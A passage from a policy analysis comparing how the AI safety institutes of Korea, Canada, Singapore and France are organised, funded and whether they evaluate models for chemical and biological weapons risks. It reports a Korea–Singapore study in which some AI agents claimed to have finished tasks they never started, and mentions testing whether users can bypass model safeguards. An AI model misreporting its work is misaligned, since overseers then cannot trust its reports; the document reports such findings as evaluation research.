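Other sessions dealt with detecting attempts to get round safeguards, with the extra help that models can give to an attacker, and with deepfakes.

These projects suit an institute inside an electronics laboratory, because software engineers can build a sandbox or a testing platform without knowing much biology. But someone still has to judge whether an answer about a pathogen is correct, and whether it would help a novice or only repeat a textbook. At Pangyo, the American laboratories led the sessions that drew most on chemistry and biology. The exchange may have given the Korean institute expertise that its host lacks, though two four-day meetings cannot replace specialists on the staff.

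The participants also visited ETRI and the Agency for Defense Development, the state body that develops weapons for Korea's armed forces. Experts there discussed CBRN red teaming and defence research on AI. The visit shows that the institute can gain access to a defence laboratory, which Japan's institute has yet to show. It is much weaker evidence of regular cooperation, because the institute has not announced an agreement with the agency and the visit took place during an event convened by a foreign government.

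American diplomats supported both meetings, while a research institute represented Korea. Neither of the institute's accounts mentions a role for Korea's foreign ministry, though Korean diplomats may have helped with the arrangements. The institute said that it would keep working closely with the State Department, which gives it a direct link to an ally's diplomats but not to Korea's own delegations under the BWC or the CWC. Its policy tasks include drafting and reviewing agreements for the international AI summits, so it has some experience of diplomacy, though on AI in general.

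### Which tests covered weapons

In May 2026 the institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had evaluated between January 2025 and April 2026. The list named the models and the test topics but gave no results, according to a June article in ZDNet Korea. Some observers had begun to question what the institute was achieving. People in the industry suspected it was reluctant to reveal how far Korean models lagged behind those of the big American companies.

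Biology is the best-documented weapons subject in the institute's testing. Kim Dong-won's article describes the work of the six technical evaluators, who test whether advanced models provide information on biological risks or could assist a cyberattack, and whether users can get round the models' safeguards. Jung Hyun-jung (2026) visited the institute for the newspaper Electronic Times and reported in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* that it tested recent models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action. So the institute carries out weapons-risk evaluations, at least on biology. Neither article links the biological tests to particular models, and it is unclear how many of the 42 evaluations included them.

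There is less evidence on other weapons. The institute lists chemical weapons as a risk, and the automatically generated questions cover CBRN subjects in general, but the institute has not described a completed chemical, nuclear or radiological evaluation. Checking whether a model reveals biological information is also a fairly modest test, closer to an exam than to a trial with human participants, and the institute has not reported any such trials.

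The institute's published detailed results concern other subjects. On 29 December 2025 the science ministry released an evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao. The institute worked on the evaluation with Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association. The model scored higher on several safety benchmarks than older models from Meta and the French company Mistral, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). In June 2026 the institute published a joint report with Singapore on whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary tasks. Some agents did their tasks well but handled data badly, and some reported finishing work they had never started. The report identified the models only by letters.

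Kim has promised to publish as much as possible in future unless the company concerned objects. That would help outsiders judge the institute's general work, but probably not its work on weapons, because publishing detailed results could be dangerous. It would be much safer to release a short statement of which models the institute had tested for biological or chemical risks, without the questions or answers.

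Kim does not expect his staff to do all the specialised testing. He told ZDNet Korea that judging whether an AI system helps someone make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging whether it makes teenagers addicted. He wants private companies to run evaluations in their own fields, while the institute helps them meet international standards. This would be a practical way to deal with the shortage of staff. For weapons, though, contractors would handle hazardous questions and answers, and the government would have to decide which contractors to trust.

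### No access before release

On 6 August 2026 the science ministry confirmed that the institute had evaluated none of the 42 models before release. Korea also had no legal or institutional channel for developers to submit unreleased models for inspection, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*. The ministry did not answer when asked whether it would introduce pre-release testing, but pointed to the published evaluation of Kanana, which it claimed few other governments had matched.

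In November, Kim said that the institute had taken part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI into use, and that it had evaluated models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models. This may be consistent with the earlier statement. An organisation can ask for a check before it introduces an AI service even if the underlying model is already public, and some of this work may have taken place after August. Neither kind of check would give the institute early access to a new American model.

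Agreements with the leading developers have not filled the gap so far. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and another with Anthropic on 18 June. The institute itself signed one with OpenAI on 17 June. OpenAI had previously made such agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. According to ZDNet Korea, OpenAI and the Korean institute will share methods, benchmarks and good practice for evaluating AI in high-risk fields, but they left the specific projects and timetable for later talks. The Anthropic agreement covers red teaming of agents, misuse in a Korean context and cybersecurity. As reported, none of the three agreements includes a commitment to pre-release access.

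In his November interview, Kim said the main task still ahead was getting access to models. He said companies do not let the institute test their products just because it wants to, and Korea would have to secure access through both diplomacy and rules. He thinks the institute should provide evidence, and companies and the government should decide what to do with it. He does not want the power to approve or block a release.

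If the United States and China ever agree to limits on AI but refuse to let each other inspect their systems, he would like Korea to step in as a third-country evaluator. He admits that this is only a hope, and that Korea would first need better technology and more skill in evaluation. In August he told British officials, who coordinate the international network's work on evaluation, that Korea would actively join any joint evaluation by the institutes. He has also raised the possibility of an international regime for AI similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*). His comparison concerns control of AI itself and does not give the institute a part in existing weapons treaties.

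The institute has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, which Korean companies could share. The facility would stop an agent that misbehaves during a test from reaching other systems, and it could also be a safer place to handle hazardous results. In November 2026 the institute and the ministry also recruited 80 volunteers to look for errors and risks, and the institute plans to open a portal in early 2027 where the public can report harm from AI. It had six technical evaluators in September, too few to expand all of this work at once.

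Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with control over its own budget and staff. He argues that its position under ETRI makes it harder to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently. Independence might let the institute hire the biologists and chemists that an electronics laboratory has little reason to employ. It would still be able to test unreleased models only if the law required developers to give it access or they agreed to do so.

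## Canada's and Singapore's institutes and their research hosts

Canada and Singapore both built their institutes around academic research. Canada's industry ministry pays a research charity to fund university projects, and it directs other projects at a government laboratory. Singapore made its institute out of a university centre that already worked on privacy and digital identity. Canadian ministers' briefing notes mentioned bioweapons from the start, but none of the 20 research grants the charity announced between June 2025 and March 2026 funded a study of whether AI helps someone make a weapon.

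### The Canadian ministry and its two research streams

Canada's institute opened on 12 November 2024 inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry ministry, with an initial budget of C$50 million (about US$36 million) over five years. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a dedicated office in the ministry oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners.

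Two other organisations do most of the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that already ran much of the national AI strategy, funds projects that academics propose. The National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's research agency, carries out projects that the government directs, either on priorities such as cybersecurity or in partnership with foreign institutes. The ministry has a contribution agreement with CIFAR and a memorandum of understanding with the NRC. It can therefore ask the NRC for a particular test, but it mostly agrees on broad terms with CIFAR and lets researchers compete for funding.

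CIFAR's share is C$27 million, according to Davidson (2026) in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. That leaves C$23 million for the NRC, the ministry's own office and everything else. The government did not break down that remainder in its launch announcement. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) and its 2025 successor, which the ministry prepared for its ministers to use in Parliament, also contain no figure for the NRC.

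The original budget is about US$7 million a year, slightly more than Korea's institute received for 2026. The government has since promised another C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* ("AI for All"). Together, the two sums are still less than the C$150 million that Canada is investing in computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's efforts to build safer AI, a figure AI minister Evan Solomon cited in Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026).

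A Research Council of experts guides CIFAR's programme. Its co-directors are Catherine Régis, of the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Papernot, of the University of Toronto. In February 2025, CIFAR named nine other members from Canada's three national AI institutes, the NRC and the University of British Columbia, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The council meets monthly by video call, and members receive a small honorarium. This is a normal way to run a research programme, and it keeps ministers out of decisions about individual grants. It also means that mostly AI researchers judge the proposals. The defence and health departments had no seat on the council when CIFAR first announced it.

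### One grant from call to result

CIPHER is one project in the CIFAR stream. CIFAR opened its first call for proposals on 30 January 2025. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported at the time that CIFAR expected to support up to six year-long projects with up to C$100,000 each. In June, CIFAR chose ten projects and gave each the full C$100,000, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). The grants also supported up to two postdoctoral researchers per project.

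CIPHER was one of the ten. Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina proposed a tool to detect foreign interference in politics. It combines AI that can process several kinds of media with the judgement of human experts. They planned to train it and then distribute it through a global network of civil society organisations. In January 2026, a year after the call, Davidson said the system was still under development.

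CIPHER's main users would be campaigners and researchers outside government. That makes sense for disinformation, because such groups often spot a disinformation campaign first and can expose it publicly. It would make much less sense for a method of testing which models help with nerve agents.

CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), which sets the rules for its next round of grants, requires researchers to send CIFAR a report after the first year and another within 45 days of finishing. They must also give a short online presentation to the Research Council and speak at the programme's annual meeting. The rules include no separate report to the ministry and no procedure for handling a dangerous finding. A researcher who made such a finding could still contact an official, but the rules do not specify whom to contact or what to leave out of the presentation.

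### The topics that won funding

CIFAR used the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads and which covers weapons of mass destruction, as the programme's initial roadmap. But the funded projects concentrated on other parts of the report.

Besides CIPHER, the first ten grants funded work on false information in the databases behind search tools, explanations of how language models reason, private data that image generators memorise, and several ways to make AI systems follow rules or human values. Others dealt with AI in programming, robotics and self-driving cars. Two grants were closer to weapons risks.

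Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto, received one for "Safe autonomous chemistry labs", in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. His safety design combines a recorder modelled on an aircraft's black box, several AI agents that supervise the work, and a digital copy of the laboratory for monitoring conditions inside it. The project aims to make these laboratories safe to run. The controls might also make a lab harder to misuse, and its records could help investigators work out what someone had made. But as described, the project does not test whether a model would help a malicious user choose or produce a toxic compound.

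The other was Gauthier Gidel's project at the Université de Montréal, which aims to find weaknesses in language models automatically. An evaluator could use such a method to check whether a model still refuses to discuss pathogens when attacked, but someone would still have to write the questions and judge the answers. So the grant may have produced a tool for weapons-risk evaluations rather than an evaluation itself.

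In November 2025, CIFAR also started two longer projects, which it calls solution networks. One deals with AI-generated evidence in the courts, and the other with AI that works poorly for speakers of minority dialects. The 12 projects of 2025 cost C$2.4 million in total. If the ten smaller ones took C$1 million, the two networks received about C$1.4 million between them.

For the second round, CIFAR wanted projects from the social sciences and humanities, and required the lead applicant to have expertise in those fields. Its list of suggested questions mentions nuclear governance and biotechnology, but only as histories that might offer lessons for AI policy, though applicants could propose other topics. In March 2026 CIFAR announced eight projects worth over C$1 million in total (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). Several study political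 persuasion and misinformation. The rest cover Indigenous governance of AI, democratic ways to set a model's values, models' grasp of social norms, certification for professional uses, and chatbots that feign empathy with patients.

The terms of this second call help explain why weapons work is a poor fit for such grants. Each project could receive up to C$70,000 a year for two years and spend no more than a fifth of its costs on computing. At most C$14,000 a year would pay for many questions to a commercial model, but not for a secure test facility. The main applicants had to hold a faculty post at a Canadian university, so a government toxicologist could join only as a collaborator. Reviewers gave 35% of the marks for potential benefit to society and 25% for originality. A weapons proposal could score well on benefit, but it would struggle on originality if it repeated an existing test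 on a new model, which is often what a government needs.

Funding research through grants does not necessarily exclude work on weapons risks. The announcements name only the winners, so someone may have proposed a study of biological risks and lost. CIFAR's second round also showed that it can steer researchers towards a subject, and it could have called for biologists as easily as sociologists. Security agencies can use grants too. The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, joined the country's main science funding council to pay for research on "robust, secure and safe" AI, according to Communications Security Establishment Canada's *CSE and NSERC to fund research* (2024). Who writes the call seems to matter more than the use of grants. CIFAR's calls came from a body with expertise in AI and a broad view of social harm, and the grants reflect that.

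Grants also have benefits that an in-house testing team would find hard to match. They brought more than 55 experts from several disciplines into the first year's work, and they train postdoctoral researchers whom the institute or the NRC might later hire. Academics can also pursue questions that no official would have thought to ask, such as how a model's reasoning relates to what it writes. But grants do not provide a team that repeats the same test every time a developer releases a new model, because researchers move on when a one-year grant ends.

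### Projects at the National Research Council

A weapons-risk evaluation would fit more naturally in the NRC stream, because the government chooses the projects there and federal employees carry them out. The ministry's 2025 note reports 13 projects in that stream but gives only examples: detecting deepfakes, making robots safe, exploring the risks of autonomous agents, and developing benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. The benchmarks could include one on chemistry or biology, but the note does not mention one.

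The institute's international work has the same emphasis. Canada and Australia lead the international network's research on AI-generated content and published an agenda for it in July 2025. Canada also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to tests, led by Singapore and Britain, of how models behave in different languages. In July 2025, the institute also signed a C$1 million partnership with its British counterpart to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

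The Canadian government's descriptions of AI risks have changed. In November 2024, officials briefed the minister to say that "bad actors" could use AI to create disinformation, get round cybersecurity measures or "more easily develop bioweapons". A year later, bioweapons appeared only in the background material, in a summary of what governments had agreed at Bletchley. By 2026, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's website listed impersonation, fraud and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". That last phrase could cover a model that helps with weapons, but it gives staff no particular reason to test for this. Korea's institute, by contrast, lists chemical and biological weapons explicitly.

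Canada's and Korea's institutes have similar budgets, so money alone cannot explain why Korea has done more on weapons. Canada divides its money among many more people and projects, and most of the projects do not involve testing. It also lacked the kind of help Korea got from the American laboratories, since its best-documented partnerships concern synthetic content, languages and alignment.

When Canada's institute opened, an unnamed senior official told The Logic that the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to ask for models before their release. The institute later signed an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses. In April 2026, Solomon said that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking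 at OpenAI protocols* (2026). These protocols are presumably internal procedures, which could show how a company responds to a dangerous request, but reading them is not the same as testing an unreleased model.

### Canada's security and health agencies

The most notable access to an advanced model went to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment, rather than to Canada's safety institute. In June 2026 Anthropic let the centre use its Mythos model (Reevely and Osman, 2026, *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*). Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that month it raised their number from about 50 to about 200. The centre protects Canadian systems, so its access is for defence rather than general safety evaluation.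 It still gains experience with Mythos, and the safety institute could benefit if the two share what they learn.

The new national strategy may bring them closer, as it commits Canada to work with frontier AI companies and foreign partners against "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". The strategy lists this commitment next to the institute's expansion but does not assign it to the institute. Another commitment, to work with police and intelligence agencies, covers fraud, extortion, cyber defence, threat detection and data protection. Chemical and biological attacks could count as national security threats, but the passage names only cyberattacks.

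Canada has the specialists to evaluate weapons risks. Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's science agency, has a centre for chemical and biological defence at Suffield in Alberta. The Public Health Agency of Canada runs the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which can handle the most dangerous viruses. Neither agency appears as a partner of the institute in the launch announcement or the two notes to ministers. They may cooperate with it informally or under arrangements that the government keeps private, as it probably would for this subject. If they do, they most likely work through the ministry's office or the NRC, since CIFAR's grants go to university researchers.

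Canada could also learn about a model's weapons risks from Britain, without running its own test. On 13 October 2026 the two governments renewed their partnership on AI security. They will exchange information on new capabilities and risks, and explore lending each other staff and coordinating evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The announcement does not mention chemical or biological weapons, but the British institute has worked on such risks with its defence ministry's laboratory and now has a secure way to share its findings with Canada. Canada would then depend on Britain for the evidence, and on Britain's access to the model.

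### Singapore's university centre

Singapore's AI safety institute began as the Digital Trust Centre. In June 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's media and telecommunications and promotes its digital industries, appointed Nanyang Technological University to set up the centre. It was to develop technologies that let people share and process data safely, protect privacy and verify identities online. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, the government's main research funder, committed S$50 million, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. The grant began that October.

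IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). That same week, governments at the Seoul summit agreed to form the international network. Using an existing centre was quick because Singapore did not need to find a building, hire a director or write a law. It also gave Singapore researchers who already knew how to test software for trustworthiness.

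The university hosts the centre, which houses the institute. IMDA is the centre's partner and answers to the digital ministry, which was called the Ministry of Communications and Information until 2024. The centre's purposes are largely economic. Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* lists them as helping industry to digitalise and building a pool of skilled people, to strengthen Singapore's position as a trusted hub for digital business. The university also runs a joint laboratory on digital trust and cybersecurity with Mastercard.

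The S$50 million is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on AI safety. IMDA and the foundation awarded it almost two years before the designation, for a broader programme that also funds work on privacy and digital identity. Canada's C$50 million covers only its safety institute, so the similar figures do not mean that the two institutes are equally well funded.

According to Nanyang Technological University, the centre was first interested in testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, checks on the origin and reliability of content, and governance. The list does not mention weapons, though testing could include them, as could the institute's task of filling gaps in the science of AI safety.

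The best-known work that Singapore's institute has done with other institutes concerns everyday use. It led multilingual tests with Britain and worked with Korea to study data leaks by AI agents. Multilingual tests could also reveal weapons risks, but only if the testers include questions on subjects such as toxins and have specialists check the answers.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute has also argued for testing complete AI systems as well as the models inside them. Its *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use applications, which add document searches, safeguards and other tools to a model. It recommends realistic conditions, representative data and clear thresholds for deciding whether a system is fit for its purpose. This approach suits a bank that wants to know whether its chatbot will mislead customers. But testers evaluating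 weapons risks need to know what the model can do when its safeguards fail, because an attacker may avoid the application and go to the model directly. The institute's approach would still help them check the safeguards in a real product.

As in Canada, other bodies in Singapore have more suitable expertise. DSO National Laboratories, the country's defence research organisation, works on protection against chemical and biological agents. HTX, the home affairs ministry's science agency, helps emergency services detect hazardous materials. Either could test AI models for weapons risks without involving the university, and both would have good reasons to keep the results secret. The university centre's public work therefore only partly shows how much attention Singapore's government gives these risks.

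### How the two arrangements compare

Singapore's regulator has more influence over its institute than Canada's ministry has over CIFAR. IMDA chose the university, helped to fund the centre, gave it the title of institute and takes part in its work. If IMDA wanted tests on biology, it could ask its partner directly. Canada's ministry could do the same with the NRC, but with CIFAR it would have to negotiate a new call, wait for academics to apply and accept the reviewers' choices. CIFAR took about four months to go from its first call to announcing the grants, and the projects then had a year to run, which is too slow for a government that wants to know what a newly released model can do.

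Canada can handle secrets more easily than Singapore. The ministry and the NRC belong to the federal government, which can give their staff security clearance and secure workplaces. A professor with a CIFAR grant may also hold a clearance, but usually works in an open university laboratory. In Singapore, the people closest to the tests work at a university. IMDA's officials could receive classified reports from the defence or home affairs laboratories, but would then have to decide how much they could pass on to the centre. Canada could keep hazardous work in the NRC stream and open research in the other, though it does not yet use the NRC stream this way.

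Nobody in either country has a clear duty to act on what the institute finds. Canada's institute funds research and informs policy but has no regulatory authority. CIFAR's researchers must report to their funder, and the ministry can pass a finding to other departments or to the developer if it thinks this is worthwhile. Singapore's centre gives the government scientific advice for its work on AI governance. IMDA has legal powers over broadcasters, telecommunications companies and others, but these were not designed to make a foreign developer fix a model that gives dangerous answers about chemistry.

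Political pressure can partly make up for this. Solomon, who promised that "we will get accountability", met OpenAI's chief executive in March 2026, and by 10 April the institute had access to the company's protocols. The minister was personally involved in that case, but a university researcher whose test turned up a problem with a pathogen would first have to get his attention.

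## France's institute, steered jointly by defence and industry officials

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, leads the French institute together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. If putting security officials in charge leads an institute to work on weapons risks, the effect should be clearest in France. One SGDSN office coordinates French action against the spread of weapons, but the SGDSN's cybersecurity agency is the part that belongs to the institute, and the best-documented security work by the institute's members concerns cyberattacks.

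### Four existing bodies

Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, ten days before France hosted an international AI summit in Paris. The government promoted it largely as a way to make people trust AI enough to use it. Chappaz said it would "enable all the people to use AI in confidence", according to indiplomacy. A government paper, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), also presented INESIA as a source of trust and called it a first in Europe, although Britain had set one up in 2023.

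INESIA brought together four bodies that already knew each other. The computer science institute Inria had held agreements with each of the other three for several years, and had worked with them on evaluation and risks for more than a year before the launch, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. Their skills differ:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, protects government networks and helps important organisations deal with attacks. Its staff know how attackers work and can handle classified information.
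- Inria has researchers who can develop new methods of testing.
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, specialises in reliable measurement. By the time INESIA opened, it had worked on AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems, according to LNE (2025).
- PEReN, a team of data scientists at the economy ministry, helps regulators examine the algorithms of digital platforms.

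None of INESIA's four members specialises in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. LNE employs chemists, but they mostly measure substances such as pollutants and check product quality. France's weapons expertise is in other bodies, including the armed forces ministry's centre for defence against chemical and biological agents at Vert-le-Petit, south of Paris, and the atomic energy commission, which designs the country's nuclear warheads. Neither is a member of INESIA, so a serious weapons-risk evaluation would need outside help.

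INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot hire people, own computers or sign contracts in its own name. The people who work on its projects are employed by its members or by a ministry. This arrangement let the government start quickly, without a new law or agency. But a developer offering pre-release access would have to sign an agreement with one of the members or with the state, and the members would then have to agree on who could see the model and the results. Japan's institute has complained of this kind of problem, and it could be worse in France, where an engineer at ANSSI can read reports that a doctoral student at Inria cannot.

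INESIA's members pay for most of its work from their own budgets, with some support from France 2030, a large state investment plan. In September 2026 Inria started a €13.5 million research programme, also under France 2030, to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Inria runs this programme as the national agency for digital research programmes, so the money should not be counted as part of INESIA's budget, though it could fund methods that INESIA later uses.

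### The SGDSN and its non-proliferation office

The SGDSN is part of the prime minister's services, not the armed forces ministry. It prepares the meetings of the defence and national security council, which the president chairs, and gets ministries to agree on matters that no single ministry controls. It also draws up the government's plans for dealing with terrorist attacks, including CBRN attacks. It could ask the armed forces, health and research ministries to help test an AI model, which would be much harder for an industry ministry.

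Nicolas Roche has led the SGDSN since 2025. He previously ran the office of then foreign minister Jean-Yves Le Drian and served as ambassador to Iran, a post in which nuclear proliferation is a central concern. When Roche first appeared before the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, its chairman pointed to his experience of diplomacy and defence. This background makes him more likely to see why it matters what weapons information a model can provide, but it doesn't show that he has asked INESIA to test for this.

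An organisation chart published by Vie publique, a government information site, shows ANSSI as one branch of the SGDSN and the directorate for international, strategic and technological affairs as another. That directorate contains a sub-directorate for non-proliferation, science and technology and another for arms exports. The non-proliferation sub-directorate coordinates the fight against proliferation across government, according to the record of a defence committee hearing at the Assemblée nationale. Because it covers both weapons and new technology, it is an obvious place to handle questions about whether AI could help someone build a weapon.

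ANSSI is the SGDSN branch with a documented connection to INESIA, as one of its four members. Inria and LNE name the SGDSN as a whole as one of INESIA's two leaders. The SGDSN's non-proliferation office is not itself a member. Its officials may attend steering meetings on the SGDSN's behalf or read INESIA's results, and such contacts would be normal between colleagues who answer to the same secretary-general. But the office's existence shows only that the SGDSN could easily involve it.

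The industry side of the steering group also has some contact with proliferation issues. The enterprise directorate houses Sisse, a service that protects strategic French companies from foreign threats. The defence committee heard from Sisse and the non-proliferation office in the same session on goods with both civilian and military uses. So officials from both of INESIA's leading bodies already deal with technology that is useful to industry and to weapons makers, and they could apply the same thinking to AI models.

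The two leaders could also disagree. The enterprise directorate promotes French AI companies, including Mistral, the country's best-known developer of language models. If a test found that a French model gave useful help with a toxin, the SGDSN might want to limit the model's release, while the directorate might worry about the company's sales. One advantage of involving the SGDSN is that the prime minister could settle such a dispute. If an industry ministry alone ran the institute, the disagreement might never reach the prime minister.

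### INESIA's three missions

The government launched INESIA to evaluate the performance and reliability of AI models, analyse systemic risks to national security, and support the regulation of AI.

Evaluating performance and reliability is closest to LNE's ordinary work. This includes testing whether a system gives consistent answers and does what its maker promised, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to buy an AI product. Such tests can be technically demanding and still reveal nothing about weapons risks, because a reliable model may also reliably explain how to make a poison.

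Weapons risks fit most naturally under national security, and they also count as "systemic risks" under the EU's AI Act, which uses the term for dangers from the most capable models, including help with CBRN weapons. INESIA could therefore test for such help without changing its mission. But the mission could equally cover attacks on computer networks, foreign manipulation of public debate or dependence on American suppliers, so it does not require INESIA to work on weapons.

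To support regulation, INESIA draws on PEReN's experience with digital platforms and LNE's with product testing. INESIA does not enforce rules itself, but its members can give regulators methods and technical advice. If regulators had to judge a developer's claim that its model was safe from misuse, their experts could check it.

### Published work on cyber risks

The four members' clearest joint product is a paper on cybersecurity, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach*, which ANSSI presented on 7 February 2025, a week after INESIA's launch. According to an ANSSI press release, the other three members, Inria, LNE and PEReN, signed it, as did the armed forces ministry's AI agency, the data protection authority and 19 foreign partners. The paper analyses how attackers could exploit AI systems and recommends ways to protect them. It shows that the group can work publicly with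 the armed forces ministry.

ANSSI also used the summit to run a crisis exercise on cyber problems linked to AI systems, with public bodies and companies taking part. The exercise was organised around 11 guiding questions. In its review of the event, ANSSI (2025) counted 57 press articles about it. Exercises like this teach people how to respond to an attack, but they do not measure what a particular model can do.

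By 2026 ANSSI was in heavy demand to assess products that contain AI. In August it sought an outside contractor to give a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). This suggests that the agency was still working out its methods, even in its own field of security testing, a year and a half after INESIA's launch.

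ANSSI can publish quickly when it wants to. Within days of several reports of progress on mathematical problems, it issued an opinion on what advances made with AI meant for cryptography. It had a strong reason to publish, because people who run secure systems needed to know whether their encryption was still safe.

France also took part in the international network's joint tests in 2025, including the multilingual tests and a round on AI agents that covered cybersecurity tasks. This gave the French bodies practice in testing models, which they would not get from writing guidance.

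These activities cover at least two cyber risks. The February 2025 paper is about attacks on AI systems, while the tests of agents on cybersecurity tasks concern how AI could help an attacker. AI help with CBRN weapons is a separate risk. A cyber team can run a model's code to see whether an attack works, but it can't safely test instructions for a pathogen in the same way. Progress on the cyber risks is therefore weak evidence of progress on weapons risks.

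INESIA's weapons work is much harder to trace than its cyber work. Neither its members' security publications nor the public descriptions of its launch show whether it has carried out a weapons-risk evaluation.

### Little work or secret work

One explanation is that security leadership has produced little work on weapons, and INESIA's membership supports this. The government can keep test results secret, but it published the list of members: a cybersecurity agency, two bodies with general expertise in AI and a team that studies digital platforms. If weapons had been a main concern at the start, adding a chemical or biological defence laboratory would have been an obvious step. Germany's case makes this explanation more plausible, because the founding decision there came from a security council and referred mainly to cybersecurity.

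The SGDSN has many other duties, including following wars and crises around the world. The defence committee's chairman noted at a hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale that the 2025 national strategic review forecasts a major war in Europe by 2030, accompanied by massive hybrid attacks. Cyberattacks and foreign propaganda are already happening, and officials who deal with them every week may see the danger that a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon as less urgent.

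The government's wider AI policy has had similar priorities. Between 2023 and 2025, the state spent €1.1 billion on the second phase of its AI strategy, which aimed mainly to spread AI through the economy, according to a national audit court report available on Vie publique. An institute whose members depend partly on innovation funding will probably find it easier to fund tests that companies want.

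The other explanation is that France does weapons-risk work but classifies it. France has the necessary laboratories, and the SGDSN is well placed to bring them together. The SGDSN also has an office for the protection of secrets, which would want to keep documents such as a detailed test of a model's knowledge of nerve agents out of public view. Institutes elsewhere that do such work, such as Korea's, also publish little about it.

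High-level attention to AI also fits this explanation. *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026) reports that President Macron devoted a whole meeting of the defence council to AI on 14 October 2026. The council's discussions are secret, so it could have ordered tests for weapons risks without the public knowing. But high-level attention does not always lead to action. When the council met, the full National Assembly had still not debated a cybersecurity law that France needed to meet an EU deadline, which had passed almost two years earlier.

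ANSSI publishes a lot despite being a security agency, but this is weaker evidence against the secrecy explanation than it may seem. Warnings about software flaws help thousands of organisations protect themselves, so publishing them usually does more good than harm. Very few people could use the detailed results of a weapons test to protect anyone, and a malicious reader might learn from them. A government could therefore quite reasonably publish information about cyber risks while saying nothing about weapons.

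The need for secrecy only partly explains why France's institute is less open than Korea's. The Korean institute has publicly named chemical and biological weapons as risks and announced its meetings with American laboratories. France could be similarly open without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

French work on weapons risks might also exist outside INESIA. The armed forces ministry's AI agency could test models with the centre at Vert-le-Petit, or the non-proliferation office could commission its own study. Such work would have little to do with where France placed its AI safety institute. Given INESIA's members, this seems at least as likely as a large secret programme inside it.

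### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a request from the SGDSN for a weapons-risk evaluation, with a date, a budget and the name of the laboratory that did the work. It would show that the work exists and that the steering group caused it. The government might never release such a document, but classified programmes usually need people and money, which can leave public evidence. INESIA's members might advertise for toxicologists or microbiologists, or an agreement between them and a defence laboratory might mention AI.

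Developers' reports are another possible source. Those that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models have named the British and American institutes as outside testers. If a French body tested a model for biological risks before its release, a similar report might mention it. The lack of a mention would be weaker evidence that no testing took place, because INESIA can test some models without the developer's permission. Mistral and others have released models that anyone can download, and a laboratory can remove their safeguards and test them on its own computers. France could therefore start testing even without access to American models.

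Parliament could ask whether INESIA tests for CBRN risks, which specialists it uses and whether the non-proliferation office receives the results. A minister could answer without describing individual tests. The defence committee already hears from the SGDSN's leaders, and in 2025 the AI minister told it that the SGDSN, ANSSI and the enterprise directorate were all contributing to the update of the national strategic review on cyber and AI, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. A clear statement that INESIA does no CBRN testing, or an audit that found none, would support the view that security leadership has so far led mainly to cyber work. A refusal to answer would leave the matter open.

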